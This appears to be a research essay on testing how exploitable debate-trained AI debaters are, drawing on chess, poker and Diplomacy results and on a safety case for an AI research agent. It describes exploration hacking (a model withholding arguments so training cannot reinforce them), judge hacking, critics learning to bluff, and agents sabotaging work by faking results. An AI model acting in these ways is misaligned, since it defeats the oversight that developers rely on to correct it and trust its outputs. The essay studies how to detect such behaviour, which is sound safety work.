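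The critic's behaviour can affect the first answer, as it did when unlimited critiques made answer accuracy collapse. In the Gemini experiment, the answerer and the critic also share one set of weights, so the model that users receive has also learned to bluff as a critic. Kenton and colleagues leave to future work how debate training affects deception more generally. If developers also run debates after training to catch a misbehaving model, the critic's arguments influence real decisions.

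If a developer keeps only the first answer, the most important weakness is a wrong solution that the judge accepts but a better critic could have exposed. The critic in the Gemini experiment did not improve consistently after the first quarter of training. If it never learned to make the objections that would expose some errors, training will keep rewarding the proposer for those errors, possibly without changing the win rate.

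## What would a dedicated attacker add, and what would its failure prove?

The most direct way to measure a debater's exploitability is to stop training it and train an attacker to beat it. If the attacker learns to win, its win rate gives a lower bound on the debater's exploitability. If it doesn't, either the debater is hard to beat or the attacker was too weak, and it takes further tests to tell which.

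### Training against a frozen debater

For debates with swapped sides, the test would work like this:

1. Freeze the judge and the debater, including the debater's prompt and how randomly it chooses its words.
2. Start the attacker as a copy of the debater, or as another capable model.
3. Have the two debate many questions from both sides, using the judge's verdict as the attacker's reward. Only the attacker learns.
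4. Save copies of the attacker at regular intervals and measure each one's win rate on questions it hasn't trained on.
5. Plot the win rate against training effort, and continue until it has stopped rising for a long time.
6. Measure the best copy again on a fresh set of questions, because the best of many measured win rates is partly luck.

Each point on the curve then gives

**lower bound on exploitability at effort e = (highest win rate that an attacker reaches with effort e or less) − 1/2**

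Freezing the debater makes it easier for the attacker to learn. Timbers and colleagues point out that once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary single-player problem, which standard reinforcement learning can handle. The attacker can keep refining a trick that works, because the frozen debater never learns to counter it as an opponent in self-play would.

A tournament lacks this search because its entrants have finished learning before they meet. Suppose a debater is slightly careless about dates, so an opponent that makes a false claim about a date wins 52% of the time instead of 50%. A match of 582 debates is too short to detect that difference. Over tens of thousands of training debates, though, it would lead an attacker to make more claims about dates, and some of them may work much better than the first ones did.

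### The claim a safety case needs

Buhl and colleagues describe a situation where such a test would matter. They sketch the case a company could make for letting an AI agent carry out its AI research, where a dishonest agent might sabotage the work by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest, and its case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by switching to any other policy.
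2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent's answers are mostly correct.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

If further training brings little improvement, that is evidence for a local equilibrium, where small changes to a debater no longer help. A very different policy might still do much better. Buhl and colleagues suspect the main obstacle is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. They say nobody can yet reliably rule this out, and they call it a major gap in their argument.

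No rating can show that debaters have reached an equilibrium, because an equilibrium must hold against every policy a debater could have, not just those in the pool. If no checkpoint in a tournament uses a winning counterargument, the ratings are the same as if it didn't exist. A rating that levels off late in training is at most evidence of a local equilibrium.

Buhl and colleagues propose training one debater, Bob, further while the other, Alice, stays frozen. If Alice's reward doesn't fall significantly, they count this as evidence that Alice was not exploration hacking.

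The reasoning works well when both debaters have the same options and swap sides. Perfect play then guarantees winning exactly half the verdicts, so if Alice still wins half against the best possible attacker, no other policy could guarantee more.

When the roles are unequal, the proposal tests only one of them. Suppose a proposer wins 60% of debates against its critic, and training the critic further doesn't reduce this. The critic may already have been playing its best response. But the proposer might have won 75% against the same critic if it had used arguments it was withholding. Testing this would require freezing the critic and training the proposer. Researchers need both runs to estimate the two-role gap.

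Exploration hacking could also spoil the test, because an attacker that starts as a copy of the debater may avoid the same arguments. Starting the attacker from a different model that the developers trust would reduce this risk, though that model may be less capable. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have tried to create debaters that deliberately underperform on certain topics, which would give researchers known cases of exploration hacking to study.

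### Has anyone attacked a frozen debater?

A short literature search found no debate study that froze a trained debater, trained an opponent only to beat it, and reported the opponent's win rate as a function of training effort.

Kenton and colleagues came closest to training a dedicated attacker in their 2026 experiment on mathematics. To find out why their critic had stopped improving, they froze the model that wrote the solutions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic. But they rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, so it had to support correct solutions as well as criticise wrong ones. An attacker would have been rewarded for getting the judge to reject solutions whether they were correct or wrong.

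The critic's slow learning is little evidence of how fast an attacker would learn. Kenton and colleagues think it is considerably harder to learn to convince a judge of the truth than to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. With few other changes, rewarding the critic for the share of verdicts against the solution would turn their experiment into an attack on the solver.

In their preliminary runs, they trained a proposer against a frozen critic, which is technically an attack on that critic. But the critic was an existing model with no debate training, and they don't report how far its win rate fell.

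### Failed attacks on beatable opponents

Timbers and colleagues' work on chess shows how an attack can fail even when the target is beatable. They trained attackers against versions of a chess program saved at different stages of its training. The attackers learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 batches of training data but not those saved after 100,000 or more, and repeat runs gave similar results. Timbers and colleagues suggest that the attackers, which started from random networks, never found a first win to learn from, but they didn't test this explanation.

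Even when it searched ahead, the program couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish at any setting above level 5. An ordinary match against a stronger setting would probably have revealed more about its weaknesses than the trained attacker did. So it makes sense to keep strong tournament opponents in the test too, and to use whichever opponent gives the highest lower bound on exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues suggest giving the attacker a better start by first training it to predict the results of the program's games against itself. A debate attacker that starts as a copy of the debater has wins to learn from straight away. But it can receive plenty of reward without ever trying the argument that would expose the debater's weakness.

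Something similar happened in Guan and Hou's debate experiment, where a model called the prover earned rewards for finding claims to which another model, the estimator, had given the wrong probability. The estimator made many such errors. Its accuracy was around 60%, and in a published example its probabilities were all close to one half, even though it had the relevant text. Yet training barely changed the prover, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. Someone who saw only the prover's results might have concluded that the estimator was hard to exploit.

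These models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the estimator was also learning during the run. Guan and Hou list training against a frozen estimator as future work. Their experiment also suggests measuring how far the attacker's behaviour has moved from its starting point. If it has barely moved, the attacker's failure provides almost no evidence about the target.

A faulty judge can also make an attack look unsuccessful. When Cao and Zhao tried Mistral 7B as a judge, it didn't follow the required output format, so the system fell back on default verdicts. Every model then won between 49% and 51% of its debates against every other model. An attacker trained with this judge would keep winning about half its debates, however good its arguments were.

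Researchers can catch these problems by running the same attack on targets with known weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues did this in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough to compute an exact best response. Against two weak players in each game, their neural-network attacker found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. Computing an exact best response is infeasible in debate, but researchers could plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. For instance, they could train a debater never to check the last quarter of a story.

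How much we can conclude from a failed attack depends on the share of planted weaknesses that the attack finds. Suppose we think there is a 70% chance that a debater has a serious weakness. If the attack finds four out of five planted weaknesses, its failure against this debater reduces that chance to 32%. If it finds one in five, the chance falls to 65%. Natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so both figures could be too low.

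### When two attackers give different answers

One attacker may miss weaknesses that another finds. In a simplified version of Texas hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared their trained attacker with a simple one that Lisý and Bowling had designed for poker. Against a player that always calls, the trained attacker found 69% of the true exploitability and the simple one found 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the trained attacker found 99% and the simple one found 65%. The simple attacker's calculations assume that the opponent will only call from then on, which is true of the first player but not the second.

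In the board game Diplomacy, the choice of attacker even changed which agent looked most exploitable. Seven players command armies on a map of Europe, and all move at the same time. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, trained agents for a version without negotiation. To attack an agent, they had an attacker play against six copies of it. Each turn, the attacker sampled a few sets of moves that the copies might make and chose the best reply from a list of candidates.

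They used two kinds of attacker. The few-shot attacker took its candidate moves from a network that imitates human players, and evaluated positions with a network from an unrelated training run. The stronger attacker also considered moves from the agent it was attacking, and evaluated positions with that agent's network. For attackers that sampled four sets of moves, the last two columns below show how far each one's average score exceeded the one seventh expected of an equal player.

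| Agent's training method | Rank in matches among the three | Few-shot attacker's gain | Stronger attacker's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPPI-2 | 1st | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| IBR | 2nd | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| FPPI-1 | 3rd | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The FPPI-2 agent, which did best in direct matches, appears to be one of the two hardest to exploit when tested with the few-shot attacker but the easiest when tested with the stronger one. The few-shot attacker's gains also shrank as the agents trained, while the gains from the strongest attack found changed little. All of these gains are lower bounds on exploitability, so they don't prove that the FPPI-2 agent was the most exploitable.

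The disagreement probably arose because the stronger attacker relied on its target's skill, so as an agent got better at judging positions, its attacker did too. The same would happen in debate if each attacker started as a copy of its target. To compare two debaters fairly, researchers should start both attacks from the same independent model. To find the highest lower bound on one debater's exploitability, they should try every promising starting point, including a copy of the debater.

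Anthony and colleagues also found that the agents were least exploitable when they chose their moves with moderate randomness, and more exploitable when they nearly always played their most probable move. A debater's exploitability may likewise depend on its sampling settings, so a result from one setting may not hold for another.

### Did the attacker beat the debater or the judge?

An attacker rewarded by a judge may learn to hack the judge, as critics in debate training have done. Wins gained this way still count towards exploitability, but developers need to know whether to improve the debater or the judge.

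An easy first check, which requires no new debates, is to show the transcripts to a second judge that took no part in training. Khan and colleagues compared judges in this way after their tournament. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) reports 20 debates between an AI system and strategies written by people, judged first by Gemini and then also by Claude and GPT-4.1. The system won 85% of them according to Gemini. With 20 debates the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so an attack would need a much larger sample.

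Researchers can also have the trained attacker debate a reference debater, preferably one from a separate training run. The invented win rates below show how the two checks work together.

| Against the target, first judge | Against the target, second judge | Against the reference, first judge | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 78% | 52% | A weakness specific to the target |
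| 80% | 52% | 79% | Judge hacking |
| 80% | 78% | 79% | A weakness both debaters share, or a trick that fools both judges |

Neither check is conclusive. A second judge weaker than the first may fail to follow a good refutation, which would make a real weakness look like judge hacking. In the third row, researchers would need an answer key or careful human readers to decide between the explanations.

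Training a new attacker against the reference debater tests whether the target is unusually easy to exploit. If the same amount of training produces an 80% win rate against both, the target is no easier to exploit than the reference, though both may be unsafe to use.

Training an attacker that argues only for wrong answers also helps. The judge's accuracy in this attacker's debates is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, the lowest accuracy any liar could cause. An attacker that argues both sides might get most of its extra wins by defending correct answers better than the debater does, which is much less worrying.

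### Is the worst case too strict?

As Timbers and colleagues point out, exploitability alone doesn't distinguish a strong chess program that loses to one particular sequence of moves from a program that always resigns. Yet an ordinary opponent might never find that sequence.

Their answer is to look at how much training an attacker needs. The program that resigns loses to its first opponent, while the strong program may hold out for a long time. In Go, their attacker took significantly longer to find a way to beat AlphaZero when AlphaZero searched more. Three imaginary debaters show what such a comparison adds:

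| Attacker's training compute, as a share of the debater's | 0% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate against a debater that always concedes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Win rate against debater X | 50% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Win rate against debater Y | 50% | 50% | 55% | 90% |

X and Y end up with the same lower bound, but Y is much harder to exploit. If the only likely attackers are opponents with up to 5% of the debater's compute, Y may be good enough. This reasoning is less reassuring if debate training continues, because the opponent could then receive far more training than the 5% limit assumes. It also fails once someone publishes an exploit. Finding the ring attack on KataGo took a trained attacker, but afterwards a person could use it without a computer's help.

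Exploitability is also less strict in debate than in chess. Every chess game begins from the same position, so one line of play can win every time. In debate, a trick that always works on 1% of questions and gains nothing on the others makes a debater exploitable by only 0.005, compared with 0.5 for a debater that always concedes.

Buhl and colleagues' safety case also allows for some errors. Their agent works in a sealed datacentre that the company resets after each task, and they argue that sabotage would take many bad actions within a single task. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, 1% of them bad, and needs 50 bad actions to do serious harm. On average, it would take only 10. To be cautious, they assume that each error is as harmful as it could be. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't extend to settings where a few mistakes could be catastrophic.

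However, a safety case that can tolerate some wrong answers may still require very low exploitability. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* contains a theorem that connects the two. For questions that break down suitably into smaller claims, the prover's answers are correct with a probability above 1 − 5ε if the debaters are within α of equilibrium, where

**α < ε / ρ^(d + 1)**

Here d is the number of rounds in which the debate breaks a claim into smaller ones, and ρ is lower when small errors about those claims have less effect on the answer. With three rounds, a ρ of 2 and a target of 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01 and α must be below 0.000625. If payoffs were ordinary win rates, it would take about 2.5 million debates to reduce the standard error to half that limit.

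The theorem gives a sufficient condition for accuracy, so debaters further from equilibrium might also be accurate enough. Until someone shows how much further they can be, an attacker's failure to make a measurable gain in a few thousand debates can't confirm that training has come close enough to equilibrium for this guarantee to apply.
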